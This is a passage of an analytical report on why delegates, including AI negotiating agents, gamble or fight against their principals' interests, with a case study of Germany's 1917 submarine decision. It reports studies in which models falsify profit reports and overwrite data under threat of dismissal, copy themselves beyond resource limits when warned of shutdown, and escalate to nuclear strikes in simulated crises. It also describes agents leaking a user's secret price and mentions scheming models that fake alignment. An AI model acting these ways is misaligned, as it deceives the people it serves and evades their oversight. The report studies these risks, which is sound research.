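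This is an argument about incentives, and there seems to be little evidence that companies act on them. Companies may also have the opposite incentives. A company that charges a flat monthly fee gains nothing from a long dispute, and one whose customers keep losing deposits will get bad reviews. Either way, the company's interest affects the agent only through the reward, the instructions or the choice of which model to sell.

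Finally, the agent might acquire aims of its own during training, such as winning for its own sake or looking tough, even though nobody asked for this. Such an agent could know exactly how much the deposit matters to the traveller and still give it little weight.

### Whether an agent has interests of its own

Many legal scholars would object that the comparison with a greedy king is misleading because software has nothing to be greedy for. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, writes that the self-interest lawyers and economists use to motivate human agents is "arguably absent" in AI agents. One therefore cannot motivate an AI agent just by giving it a bonus or a share of the profits. Kolt also thinks that the problem with AI agents is often competence rather than motivation, which is the usual problem with human agents. A chief executive may enrich himself at the shareholders' expense,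 while an AI customer-service agent may give wrong information because a question is unfamiliar.

If an AI agent has no interests of its own, its failures to serve the user should come only from a lack of skill or from gaps in what the user and the developer specified.

Liang and Xu's results support part of this view. The weakest models in their experiment agreed to contracts that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-tier models and none for the most capable ones. Because this mistake disappears as models become more capable, it looks like incompetence. The models also closely followed the weights in their instructions. The stated cost of delay accounted for 90% of the differences in how the profit was divided that the experiment was designed to produce.

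Other results are harder to explain by gaps in the instructions. Liang and Xu gave every model the same instructions and had each bargain against a copy of itself. On average, the buyer got 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The differences persisted when the agents could exchange only numbers. Training had evidently given these models different bargaining tendencies that no user had asked for.

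Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, found a tendency closer to the one discussed here. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models. In some, the agent had only a written description of what its user wanted, while in others it could consult a user, played by another language model, during the talks. Agents that could consult a user presented flexible preferences as fixed limits in 17.35% of runs, compared with 2.92% for agents that could not. One user called its target "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable.

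Habit seems a more likely explanation for the false firmness than unclear instructions or a deliberate tactic. A model that has read about thousands of negotiations may talk like a tough negotiator without having any aim that toughness serves. The user in that case had specified the preference clearly, and false firmness had almost no relation to how much the agents won.

Some researchers think that trained systems can have motives as well as habits. Gabison and Xian list scheming among the behaviours that threaten a principal's oversight. A scheming model, in their sense, keeps motives that conflict with its principal's and pretends to be aligned during the later stages of training. Such a model might keep counting gains more heavily than losses even after its reward and instructions were improved.

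The bargaining model assumes only that the agent's choices weigh gains and losses unequally, so it applies whichever side of this dispute is right. A badly written reward can produce that imbalance even in a system with no inner life. Kolt is probably right that most AI agents have nothing like a king's interest in estates, but their bias ratio can still differ from 1. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy. One more sentence of instructions will solve the problem if the agent ignores the deposit because nobody mentioned it, but it may make no difference if the agent has learned to value winning.

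Kolt also quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that an AI program that cared about its own resources would have conflicts of interest whenever it worked for somebody else. Jackson and Morelli's condition suggests this is too broad. An agent that received 1% of its user's gains and bore 1% of the losses would make the same choice as the user between settling and fighting. The conflict appears when the shares differ, for instance because the agent starts with an empty account and cannot pay its 1% of a loss.

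### Do negotiating models undercount their users' losses?

The evidence is thin, and much of it suggests that AI delegates don't fight too much. Liang and Xu's agents reached an agreement in 98.9% of negotiations. They wasted money by taking too long to agree, and rarely by walking away.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 AI models that had to represent one person while talking to another whose interests might conflict. In one illustration, a user wants $15,000 for a used car, would accept $12,000 and tells the agent to keep the lower figure secret. The buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, and the agent reveals it. The buyer then offers $11,500, and the agent accepts. In the model, this agent has a ratio below 1, because it gives more weight to losing the sale than its user does. Li and Shi trace such failures to a trained tendency to please whoever is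 speaking.

Nine of the 13 models failed at most a fifth of the tests. Three failed more than half, mainly because they refused reasonable requests. But Li and Shi's test had no category for turning down a good settlement, so an agent with a ratio of 4 could have done well on it.

The agents in Pan and colleagues' experiment bargained harder when a user was present, making 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9, and won their users 13.7% more. Failed negotiations counted as zero, so the better deals more than made up for any losses from broken-off talks. The payouts don't account for the time a real user would have spent answering the agent's questions.

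This experiment also didn't put either user at risk of losing something they already had, which is the condition that makes the bargaining range disappear. If the talks failed, both users simply gained nothing. A direct test would give the user a deposit that they could lose, vary its size and record the lowest offer that the agent accepts. When the user's expected loss from a fight rises by $100, an agent that counts losses properly should lower its minimum by $100, while an agent with a bias ratio of 4 would lower it by only $25.

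## Gambling to avoid removal

A delegate with a high bias ratio gives too little weight to losses whether its side is ahead or behind. Other leaders are careful while they are winning, but once they expect to lose office over a bad result, a worse one does them no further harm. They will then take a gamble with a poor average outcome if it is their only chance of keeping the job. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection.

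### Judging leaders by results

*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) examines how citizens can control a leader who knows far more than they do about a foreign conflict. Citizens can see that a war ended badly, but they usually can't tell whether it was a sensible war with an 80% chance of success or a reckless one with a 20% chance. So they have to judge the leader by the outcome rather than by how wise the decision was at the time.

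Citizens have a good reason to follow this rule. If they forgave every leader who blamed bad luck, an adventurous leader could start hopeless wars without fear of removal. But they will sometimes remove a good leader who made the best possible decision in a hard case. The rule also gives a leader whose war is failing a reason to continue it.

Suppose stopping now would leave the country with a loss of 10. Fighting on has a 20% chance of recovering everything and an 80% chance of raising the loss to 30, so the average loss is 24. Well-informed citizens would stop. But if they dismiss any leader who ends a war with a loss, the leader will fight on, because a 20% chance of staying in office is better than none. A leader who faces dismissal before any fighting begins may be tempted to start a war for the same reason.

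### Why a losing leader likes risk

If ignorance were the whole problem, citizens could solve it by learning more. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that leaders may gamble even when everybody knows everything. In their model a leader needs the support of at least half of a group of n people, called the selectorate. The dispute ends with an outcome x between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best result for the leader's country. The leader cares only about keeping office, and the chance of doing so is approximately

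u(x) = Φ[√n × (s(x) - 1/2)].

Here u(x) is the leader's chance of staying after outcome x, s(x) is the probability that any one member of the selectorate then supports the leader, and 1/2 is the share of support the leader needs. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal (bell-shaped) curve, which turns any number into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(-1) is about 16%. The factor √n makes the leader's chance of staying depend more sharply on the outcome as the group grows, because individual whims average out.

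With 200 people and s(x) = x, the formula gives these results:

| Outcome for the country | Leader's chance of staying |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 92% |
| 0.7 | 99.8% |

On a graph, this is an S-shaped curve. (Goemans and Fey simplify the spread of the vote. An exact calculation gives a steeper curve of the same shape.)

A leader heading for a result of 0.4 for the country has an 8% chance of staying in office. A risky strategy that leads to 0.3 or 0.5 with equal probability has the same average result, but it raises the leader's chance to 25%. For a leader heading for 0.6, a similar gamble between 0.5 and 0.7 lowers the chance from 92% to 75%. So even a leader with no taste for gambling would seek risk when losing and avoid it when winning. Fearon doubted that many leaders like risk, but Goemans and Fey point out that he had in mind leaders who would gamble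 whatever their position.

The best gamble for the leader at 0.4 is much bigger, with a 35% chance of total defeat and a 65% chance of an outcome of about 0.61. It gives the leader a 62% chance of staying. The leader has no reason to limit the damage in the bad case, since a leader with an outcome of 0.3 would lose the job almost as surely as one with an outcome of 0. This would change if total defeat meant prison or death for the leader and not just retirement, but Goemans and Fey leave that possibility for later work.

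Citizens would do better if they could promise not to punish a leader who starts from a weak position. Goemans and Fey think such a promise is not credible, because after a bad result the citizens have no reason to keep the leader. This is a commitment problem between a leader and the leader's own side.

Whether the losing side gambles also depends on how much its opponent will concede to prevent it. In Goemans and Fey's bargaining game, the first leader offers a division of the prize, and the second accepts it or gambles. The first leader needs half of the prize for an even chance of staying in office. The second leader's support is α times that leader's share, so the second leader needs 1/(2α) of the prize for the same chance. If α is 0.75, the second leader needs two thirds. The two leaders then need more than the whole prize between them, and the first would rather face the gamble than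 give up so much. If α is 1.25, the second leader needs only 40%, so both can stay in office and they settle. Goemans and Fey prove that when the second leader is losing and the selectorates are large, the game ends in a gamble if α is below 1 and in a settlement if it is above 1.

### A fight that neither principal wants

Goemans and Fey leave out the cost of war to keep the model simple, and expect the same logic to hold when it is included. The following example, invented for this report, includes a cost.

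Two sides dispute a prize of 1. The first side's principal keeps its delegate only if the delegate obtains at least 0.5. Fighting destroys 0.2 of the prize. If they fight, the first side gets 0.7 and the second gets 0.1 with probability 0.4. Otherwise, the first side gets nothing and the second gets 0.8.

| | First side's average | Second side's average | First delegate's chance of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
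| Fight | 0.28 | 0.52 | 40% |
| Settle at 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Settle at 0.5 to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Toss a coin for 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 50% |

Both principals would be better off than after a fight with any settlement that gives the first side between 0.28 and 0.48, such as 0.4. But the first delegate would lose its position after any of these settlements, and it has a 40% chance of keeping it after a fight. It would gladly accept 0.5, but the second side expects 0.52 from fighting and won't concede that much, so they fight.

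The second side is reasonable and counts its costs in full. The first delegate knows the odds as well as anyone and gets no private benefit from fighting itself. The two sides fail to settle only because the first principal's pass mark is 0.50 and the second side will give at most 0.48. If the first principal lowered the pass mark to 0.48, a settlement would be possible.

### Why not toss a coin?

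If the delegate wants a gamble, it should be able to find a less destructive one than war. Powell argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that war is a destructive lottery, so any two sides would always do better with a lottery that had the same odds and destroyed nothing, even if they liked risk.

In the example, suppose they toss a coin. The first side gets 0.8 of the prize on heads and nothing on tails, and the second side takes the rest. The first delegate then has a 50% chance of staying instead of 40%, and both principals do better on average than in a fight. A smaller prize with better odds would suit the first delegate even more. If a lottery gives the first side 0.5 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, the delegate stays 90% of the time, and the two sides average 0.45 and 0.55.

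So the wish to gamble can't explain a costly fight on its own. Something must also stop the two sides from agreeing on a lottery or respecting the result. Whoever loses the coin toss wants to fight. If it lands tails, the first delegate is about to lose its position and would rather fight for a 40% chance of keeping it. If it lands heads, the second side is left with 0.2, but could expect 0.52 from fighting. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves the parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court anyway.

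States have no court above them to enforce the toss, but the traveller and the owner in the refund case could sign an agreement to accept an arbitrator's decision. Their software agents could also generate a random number that neither side controlled. A lottery that avoids a fight should therefore be available much more often in commercial disputes than in wars.

Even then, the principal has to give the delegate as much credit for a lucky toss as for a victory, and no more blame for an unlucky toss than for a defeat, which seems doubtful. Citizens may forgive a president who lost a province in battle, but they would probably dismiss one who lost it on a coin toss, and perhaps one who had merely agreed to the toss. War is more useful to a leader in trouble because citizens can't easily tell a desperate gamble from a sound policy that failed. Similarly, few travellers would let an agent stake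 their refund on a random number, though some would let it go to court on similar odds.

### Germany's submarine decision in 1917

Goemans and Fey test their model on one case, Germany's decision on 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. Its submarines would sink ships around Britain, including neutral ones, without warning. Under the laws of the time, a warship had to stop an unarmed merchant ship, search it and make sure the crew was safe before sinking it. Gay (2026) explains in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* that a submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to shoot or ram, and that some apparent merchant ships carried hidden British guns. But hundreds of Americans had already died in submarine attacks, and an unrestricted campaign was likely to bring the United States into the war.

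For the model to fit, Germany's leaders must have expected to lose power if the war ended the way it was going, and Britain's leaders must have felt safe. Using the submarines must also have widened the spread of possible results, not just improved the average.

The evidence on the first point is fairly strong. Before the war the Socialists had become the largest party in the German parliament, with 110 seats. The ruling class refused to grant workers political reform in return for their sacrifices, and planned to reward them with conquered land and payments from the defeated countries. Generals and industrialists warned that an "insufficient peace", which left the people with nothing but higher taxes, would bring down the monarchy. British leaders could instead keep workers' support by extending the vote, and in 1918 they passed a law that more than doubled the electorate.

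By the end of 1916 Germany was not heading for a peace that would pay for all this. General Ludendorff, who ran the army with Field Marshal Hindenburg, wrote after the war that defeat had seemed inevitable if the fighting lasted. Britain's most senior general told the new prime minister, David Lloyd George, that no officer of standing doubted Britain could win.

Many German leaders also understood the risk. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg called the campaign an all-or-nothing gamble with Germany's existence. When he asked where the country would stand if the admirals were wrong, they asked where it would stand in the autumn if it had not used the submarines. The day before the decision, Hindenburg noted that he expected war with America.

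British leaders knew about the submarine threat too, but in December Lloyd George demanded "complete restitution, full reparation, effectual guarantees", terms that they knew Germany would reject. Goemans and Fey conclude that Britain preferred to risk the submarines rather than accept a peace that would have kept Germany's rulers in power.

For several months the submarines sank at least as much shipping as the navy had promised. But Britain organised its merchant ships into protected convoys and held out, the United States entered the war on 6 April 1917, and Germany lost.

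A simpler explanation is that the German leaders miscalculated. Holtzendorff, the head of the naval staff, argued for the campaign in a memorandum of 22 December 1916 and promised "an absolute certainty of success". He expected to sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month and frighten off two fifths of neutral trade, which would cut Britain's ocean trade by 39% and force it to ask for peace within five months. He thought a lack of ships would keep American troops from arriving in any numbers. The historian Holger Herwig stresses in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* that the plan used slide-rule calculations to guarantee success. If the leaders believed this, they chose the campaign because it seemed best for Germany, not because they feared losing power.

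But Holtzendorff was arguing for his own service's plan, much like the biased adviser in Davis's model. Not everyone believed him, and at least some of the decision-makers knew they were gambling. Ludendorff said in early 1917 that, whatever the navy promised, he did not expect submarines to force England to submit and hoped only for a "sensible peace".

This does not explain why they gambled. A German patriot with no office to lose might have taken the same risk to save the country from defeat, and Holtzendorff himself warned that exhaustion would be fatal for Germany. Some workers' organisations also wanted a peace with compensation, so it is hard to be sure that ordinary Germans would have refused the gamble, as the first principal would in the example above. Prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice, also predicts that people seek risk when they see themselves as losing, whether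 or not their jobs depend on the result. Goemans and Fey object that the theory is hard to test, because researchers seldom know in advance what a leader will count as a loss.

Fearon's two explanations fit less well. Germany had already begun unrestricted submarine warfare in 1915 and 1916 and backed down both times, so Britain would have learned little about its resolve from a third attempt. Germany's leaders also don't seem to have mainly feared that Britain would break a peace treaty. They were willing to restore Belgium on certain conditions, even though restoring it would have made a later attack on Germany easier, and most of their new demands were for land and money.

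Steffen (2004), in *The Holtzendorff Memorandum of 22 December 1916*, emphasises that the German leadership was also divided, and that Hindenburg and Ludendorff finally won the Kaiser's support. Bethmann Hollweg had opposed the campaign for months, and a member of parliament wrote in his diary that the chancellor would soon lose his post unless he gave in. On this reading, a threat of removal did matter, but it came from the generals and made the chancellor accept a gamble that others wanted to take.

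It is also unclear whether Germany's rulers had any settlement to refuse. *The German "Peace Offer"* (1916), an internal paper on Germany's own peace proposal, assumed that the enemy would reject it and be blamed for continuing the war. Goemans and Fey chose the case for its importance and admit that it can't replace a statistical test. The case makes their explanation plausible for Germany's rulers as a group, but it doesn't show that fear for their own positions was decisive.

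### When leaders can afford to settle

Conversely, Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans (2010) argue in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* that leaders are more willing to make concessions for peace when the outcome has little effect on their chance of staying in office, and when losing office is not too unpleasant. Both conditions hold more often in democracies. Voters dismiss leaders for many reasons besides wars, and a defeated democratic leader can usually retire safely, while a fallen dictator may go to prison. Debs and Goemans use this to explain why democracies rarely fight each other, which Jackson and Morelli attribute to democratic leaders being less biased.

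In the earlier example, suppose the delegate counts everything its principal gets in full and values keeping its position as much as the whole prize. If missing the pass mark means certain removal, the fight is worth 0.28 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.68 to the delegate, so it will turn down the 0.48 that the other side could offer. If missing the mark makes removal only 25 percentage points more likely, the fight is worth 0.28 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.38, and the delegate will accept a split of 0.4 to 0.6.

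A less attractive position has the same effect as a smaller risk of removal. But the delegate has to care about something besides its position. Otherwise, it would fight even if missing the mark raised the risk of removal by only one point.

Leaders may also be safer if they didn't start the war. In *Peace at What Price?*, the political scientist Sarah Croco argues that the public holds leaders responsible for a war depending on whether they had a part in the decision to fight it. She uses this to explain why some leaders continue wars they will probably lose. A successor who had no part in that decision can end such a war with less political damage.

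### What an AI delegate would need

An AI delegate gambles in this way only if its result is judged as a pass or a fail, or if a bad result could get it replaced. It must also expect to fail if it settles, and have a risky option that might still let it pass.

Suppose the traveller tells the refund agent not to come back with less than $500. With the original 60% chance of winning, the owner would pay up to $700, so the agent can easily meet the minimum. It might even be too timid and accept $500 at once, since a larger refund wouldn't make it any more successful.

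Now suppose the traveller has lost the photographs of the broken boiler and the chance of winning falls to 30%. Going to court is worth $200 to the traveller, and the owner will pay at most $400. If the owner offers $390, the traveller should take it. The agent refuses and files a claim, because going to court gives it a 30% chance of passing and settling gives it none. On average, this costs the traveller $190.

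Taking away the agent's authority to file claims would prevent this gamble. But the agent would still have no reason to prefer $390 to nothing, so it might try something else, such as bluffing about evidence that the traveller doesn't have.

None of this requires the agent to fear being shut down. A president cares about the pass mark because staying in office depends on it, but an agent might care about passing because its training rewarded it or its instructions asked for it. Developers often train agents on tasks scored only as success or failure. An agent trained like this may turn down the $390 even if it is indifferent to its own future. The argument therefore holds even if Kolt is right to doubt that AI agents have any self-interest.

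A threat of replacement could also lead an AI agent to gamble if it wanted to continue operating. Replacement could favor gambling even among agents that have no such wish and don't know they are competing. If a company tries 20 versions of an agent on a few disputes each and keeps the one with the best results, it will tend to pick a version that took big risks and was lucky.

Unlike the citizens in Downs and Rocke's model, principals can often get a full record of what the agent knew and did, which would let them judge its decision and not just the result. But this only helps if somebody reads the record, and a traveller who hired an agent to avoid dealing with a refund claim will probably look only at the size of the refund.

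A high bias ratio makes an agent too aggressive in both strong and weak cases. A pass mark instead makes it timid in the strong case and reckless in the weak one, and researchers can look for this pattern in simulated crises with language models.

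## Do language models take wild risks when they are losing?

If a principal grades its agent pass or fail, the agent has the most reason to gamble when it is behind and time is running out. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, put three language models in roughly that position. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself.

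On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's next move, announced its own move and then chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides chose at the same time from the same 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to a nuclear strike on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number, from -95 for surrender to 1,000 for full nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration counted as 125, and a tactical nuclear strike on a military target counted as 450.

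Nine games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew in advance. Half of those twelve, though, ended in an outright win well before the deadline.

| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
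| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

(The wins leave out games between copies of the same model.)

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. Without one, the most extreme action it reached in a game had a median of 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, the median was 900, between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning before doing so. Its win rate rose from 0% to 75%. Its record against Claude, the strongest player in the open-ended games, went from 0-3 to 3-0, so facing Claude less often in the deadline games doesn't explain the improvement.

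In one game the models competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", ordered a tactical nuclear strike and won.

The other two models acted at about the same level with or without a deadline, so the deadline effect is specific to GPT-5.2.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, starting with a symbolic gesture, and none of the three models chose one in any game. The mildest move any model made was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened in about 7% of moves. Payne suggests that training may have made giving in harder to learn than escalating, or that the models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The rules of the game may provide a simpler explanation.

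### What counted as winning

A model won by moving a territory score five points in its favour, or by being ahead at the deadline. Each turn, the score moved towards the side that chose the more extreme action, and it moved further when the gap between the two actions was bigger. Making a concession therefore almost guaranteed losing ground. A model could propose a ceasefire, but the game had no ending that rewarded one.

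A model could win even by making a threat. On turn 11 of a game limited to 12 turns, Claude needed about one more point to win. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won outright.

The score also left out nearly all the harm of a nuclear war. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, which weakened them in later turns, but dead civilians and ruined cities didn't lower either side's score. In the terms of the bargaining model, neither delegate had much internalised cost, and one side's gain was always the other's loss. The bargaining range was therefore almost zero, and hardly any settlement would have been better for both models than fighting.

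The leader's own fate didn't affect the score either. One scenario warned of "imprisonment or execution of your leadership", but defeat there had the same effect on the score as defeat in any other scenario. A leader's incentive to gamble to stay in office depends on a possible outcome that is tolerable for the country but disastrous for the leader. This scenario had no such outcome, because the warning also said that the country would lose its independence.

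GPT-5.2 seems to have understood this. Near the end of a game in that scenario, it wrote that it was "currently losing on the only victory metric (territory)". A model that escalates after writing this may just be following its instructions.

Escalating was also a good way to win, at least for GPT-5.2. A gamble for resurrection has a worse average result than settling, but GPT-5.2 reached the nuclear threshold of 450 in all eight of its deadline games against other models and won six of them. Judged by the score, its mistake was to hold back in the open-ended games. It often recognised that it was losing those games but stayed cautious, which suggests that falling behind was not enough to make it gamble.

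One could object that nobody told the models that lives were worthless. A human leader would care about the dead even if deaths didn't affect the score, and the models can certainly describe what a nuclear weapon does. GPT-5.2 did give some weight to the deaths, describing its strikes as limited to military targets and away from cities. Gemini, however, threatened to launch everything it had at the other side's population centres.

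I think that is too generous to the scoreboard explanation in one respect only: it assumes the models took the deaths to be real.

The models may have treated the exercise as a game in which nobody dies. If they did take the deaths seriously, the experiment shows that a model can give almost no weight to an enormous loss of life when its instructions stress something else. That would be a gap in the objective, like the traveller's unmentioned deposit but on a much larger scale. It would not show that the models wanted to stay in power.

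### Deadlines, accidents and headlines

Payne's tournament didn't include any scenario both with and without a deadline. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. In the games with deadlines, Payne told the models, depending on the scenario, that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, that it wanted to overthrow the government, or that the winner would take everything. The instructions for the first-strike scenario included the statement that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Some of GPT-5.2's aggression may have come from this language rather than the deadline, and Payne concedes in a footnote that he can't fully separate the two. He mentions in an appendix that in earlier rounds, GPT-5.2 faced the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline and tended to de-escalate. That suggests the deadline did matter, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

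The simulation also included random accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games.

Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars were accidents. It chose the final warning (950) in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes (725) in the other, and the program changed both to full nuclear war (1,000). Payne writes in several footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose full nuclear war, but he corrects this in the main text. Only Gemini deliberately chose it, once, on the fourth turn of a first-strike game.

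The accidental wars still count towards the summary figures, including the median of 900. Going by the peaks Payne lists for each scenario, replacing the two wars with what GPT-5.2 actually chose would lower that median to roughly 790, still a very large jump from 175.

Payne's tables show less tactical nuclear use than the 95% of games he is quoted as giving in King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). The tables count every action from 450 upwards as tactical use, including 850 and 950, which his own list of options describes as threats. Even on this broad count, Claude reached tactical use in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The 95% in the headline refers to games in which both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons.

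Models look much less warlike in a set-up with no opponent to beat and no score. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, what a state should do in 76 crises. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers. Three of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or strikes more often when they were also told that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response.

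Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. When answers vary this much between repeats of the same question, 21 games can support only tentative conclusions.

Their benchmark varied neither the deadline nor who was winning, so it doesn't replicate Payne's tournament. No one seems to have directly replicated the tournament with newer models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all three models he used.

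### Bets with the same average

In Payne's game the more extreme move was often the better one. To test whether a model seeks risk for its own sake, an experimenter has to keep the average result the same and change only how widely the results vary. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) did this with an investment game in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*. The model starts with $100, and in each round it can take its money and leave or choose one of three bets.

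| Bet | Chance of winning | Payout per dollar | Average loss per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 50% | $1.80 | 10 cents |
| Middle | 25% | $3.60 | 10 cents |
| Riskiest | 10% | $9.00 | 10 cents |

These are the exact terms for two of the six models. For the other four, the safest and riskiest bets also had the same average loss. A player who wants as much money as possible should leave at once.

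The six models were Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. All are small or cheap models built for speed and are now well out of date.

Some prompts told the model to set itself a target amount and base its decisions on it. Without this instruction, the model chose the riskiest bet 26% to 32% of the time. This rose to 38% with the instruction, and to 42% if the prompt also told the model to maximise its reward. Bankruptcies roughly doubled, from 19% of games to 36%. An instruction to maximise the reward, without a target, did not change the bankruptcy rate.

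The theory of pass marks predicts this. Suppose a model has $100, a betting limit of $70 and a target of $500. Winning a $70 bet would leave it with $156 on the safest option, $282 on the middle one and $660 on the riskiest, so only the riskiest can reach the target in one round.

But a delegate that only wants to reach a target should stop once it reaches it, and the models often raised their targets. By a strict count, they did this during play in 25% to 37% of the games with a target. After turning $100 into $200, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it would aim for at least $500.

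The size of the effect is also uncertain. Gemma chose the riskiest bet slightly less often when it had a target. Many replies from the two OpenAI models hit a length limit before stating a decision, and the scoring program then used the last option the reply mentioned. In the replies that did state a decision, these models chose the riskiest bet about 5% of the time without a target and 20% to 26% of the time with one. The direction is the same, but the rates are far lower, so the overall figures of 38% and 42% are probably too high.

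Lee and colleagues also had the models play a slot machine that kept an average of 10 cents of every dollar bet. When each bet had to be $10, no model went bankrupt in more than 3% of its games. When the models could choose their bet size, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72% of games, depending on the model. In a follow-up, Llama went bankrupt in 5% of games when it had to keep the bet size it picked at the start, and in 85% when it could change it after seeing the result of each round.

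Models that could choose their bets increased them, relative to the money they had left, by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win. Part of the increase after a loss is arithmetic, since a loss shrinks the balance and makes the same bet a larger share of it. The models took more risk when they were losing, but they also took more when they were winning, whereas a leader with a safe position should take less.

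This betting looks more like a bad habit than a strategy. In a further test with five of the models, letting them choose their bets raised the bankruptcy rate by 22 percentage points on average. The increase fell to 8 points when the models were told outright that the game loses money and that stopping at once is best. The models were betting only their own money, so these experiments can't show how a model treats a principal's losses.

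### When the agent itself could be removed

The models that gambled in these experiments had no position to lose, and in Payne's games only a fictional leader could lose one. A few other studies put the agent's own survival at stake.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed models in a grid world modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents die if they run out of energy. In one test, two agents stood side by side with very little energy left and no food anywhere. GPT-4o killed the other agent for its energy in 83% of trials and two Gemini models did so in 50%, while the Claude and GPT-4.1 models never did. When the prompt added that the model was playing a simulation game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign of a genuine survival instinct, but it could equally mean that GPT-4o acts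 out whatever story the prompt suggests. Either way, the attacker was taking the only energy available, not risking someone else's resources.

A threat of dismissal is closer to a political leader's situation. In *Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), four models managed a company's accounts. The instructions said that repeated losses would get the model dismissed and that its work might go unchecked. The company made a profit in the first two years, and all four models reported this correctly in each of five runs. In the first year of losses, the models reported a false profit in 7 of the 20 runs, and by the third year of losses they did so in 14. In some runs they also overwrote the original data.

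Here the agent did deceive its principal in a way that could protect its job. But the threat was the same every year, so comparing good and bad years can't separate the effect of the threat from a general reluctance to report bad news. Faking a report is also different from taking a gamble. A president can't hide a lost war, but an agent that writes its own reports may be able to report a fail as a pass without taking any risk in the dispute.

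*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of a threat, because it describes the same task with and without one. An agent had to do a job on a computer cluster without using any extra resources. It broke this rule by successfully copying itself in 20% of runs, and in 30% when the instructions included a warning that failure would lead to its shutdown and replacement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet never copied itself in either condition. The increase is small, the models are old, and breaking a limit on computing resources is very different from refusing a settlement.

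There is reasonable evidence that deadlines and targets can make some models take more risk, and weaker evidence that a threat of removal can make some of them cheat. None of these experiments offered a model a deal that was good for its principal but threatened the model's own position, so they don't show whether a model would turn one down to protect itself. A proper test would have to offer such a deal, and vary the threat of replacement separately from what the principal stands to lose.

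## Why a principal might choose a delegate that fights

In the cases so far, the delegate's aims differed from the principal's because of a careless reward, a vague instruction or a badly chosen pass mark, and a principal who understood the difference would want to remove it. But a principal can also benefit from the difference. The owner of the holiday flat, for instance, did better with an agent that counted only half of her court costs, as long as the other side knew this. Economists use the term "strategic delegation" for picking a delegate with different aims in order to bargain better.

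The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) how a negotiator can gain from being unable to give way. If a car buyer cannot go above $10,000 and the seller knows it, the seller must choose between $10,000 and no sale. A delegate with fixed orders and no authority to change them puts the buyer in that position, and so does a delegate who would rather walk away than pay more.

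Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) applied this to companies. Suppose two firms make the same product for $40 a unit, and the price in dollars is 130 minus the total number of units they sell. If both managers maximise profit, each firm earns $900. Now one owner bases 55% of her manager's bonus on profit and 45% on sales revenue. Her manager sells more, the rival sees this coming and cuts back, and she earns $1,008 while the rival earns $576. If the rival's owner copies her, both earn $648. Both would be richer if neither had done it, but an owner who went back to rewarding only profit would fall to $576. (The numbers are invented.)

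An overeager sales manager costs a firm some profit, but two tough delegates can do much more damage in a dispute that could end in war or in court. This changes which principals should want a tough delegate.

### One hawk and one dove

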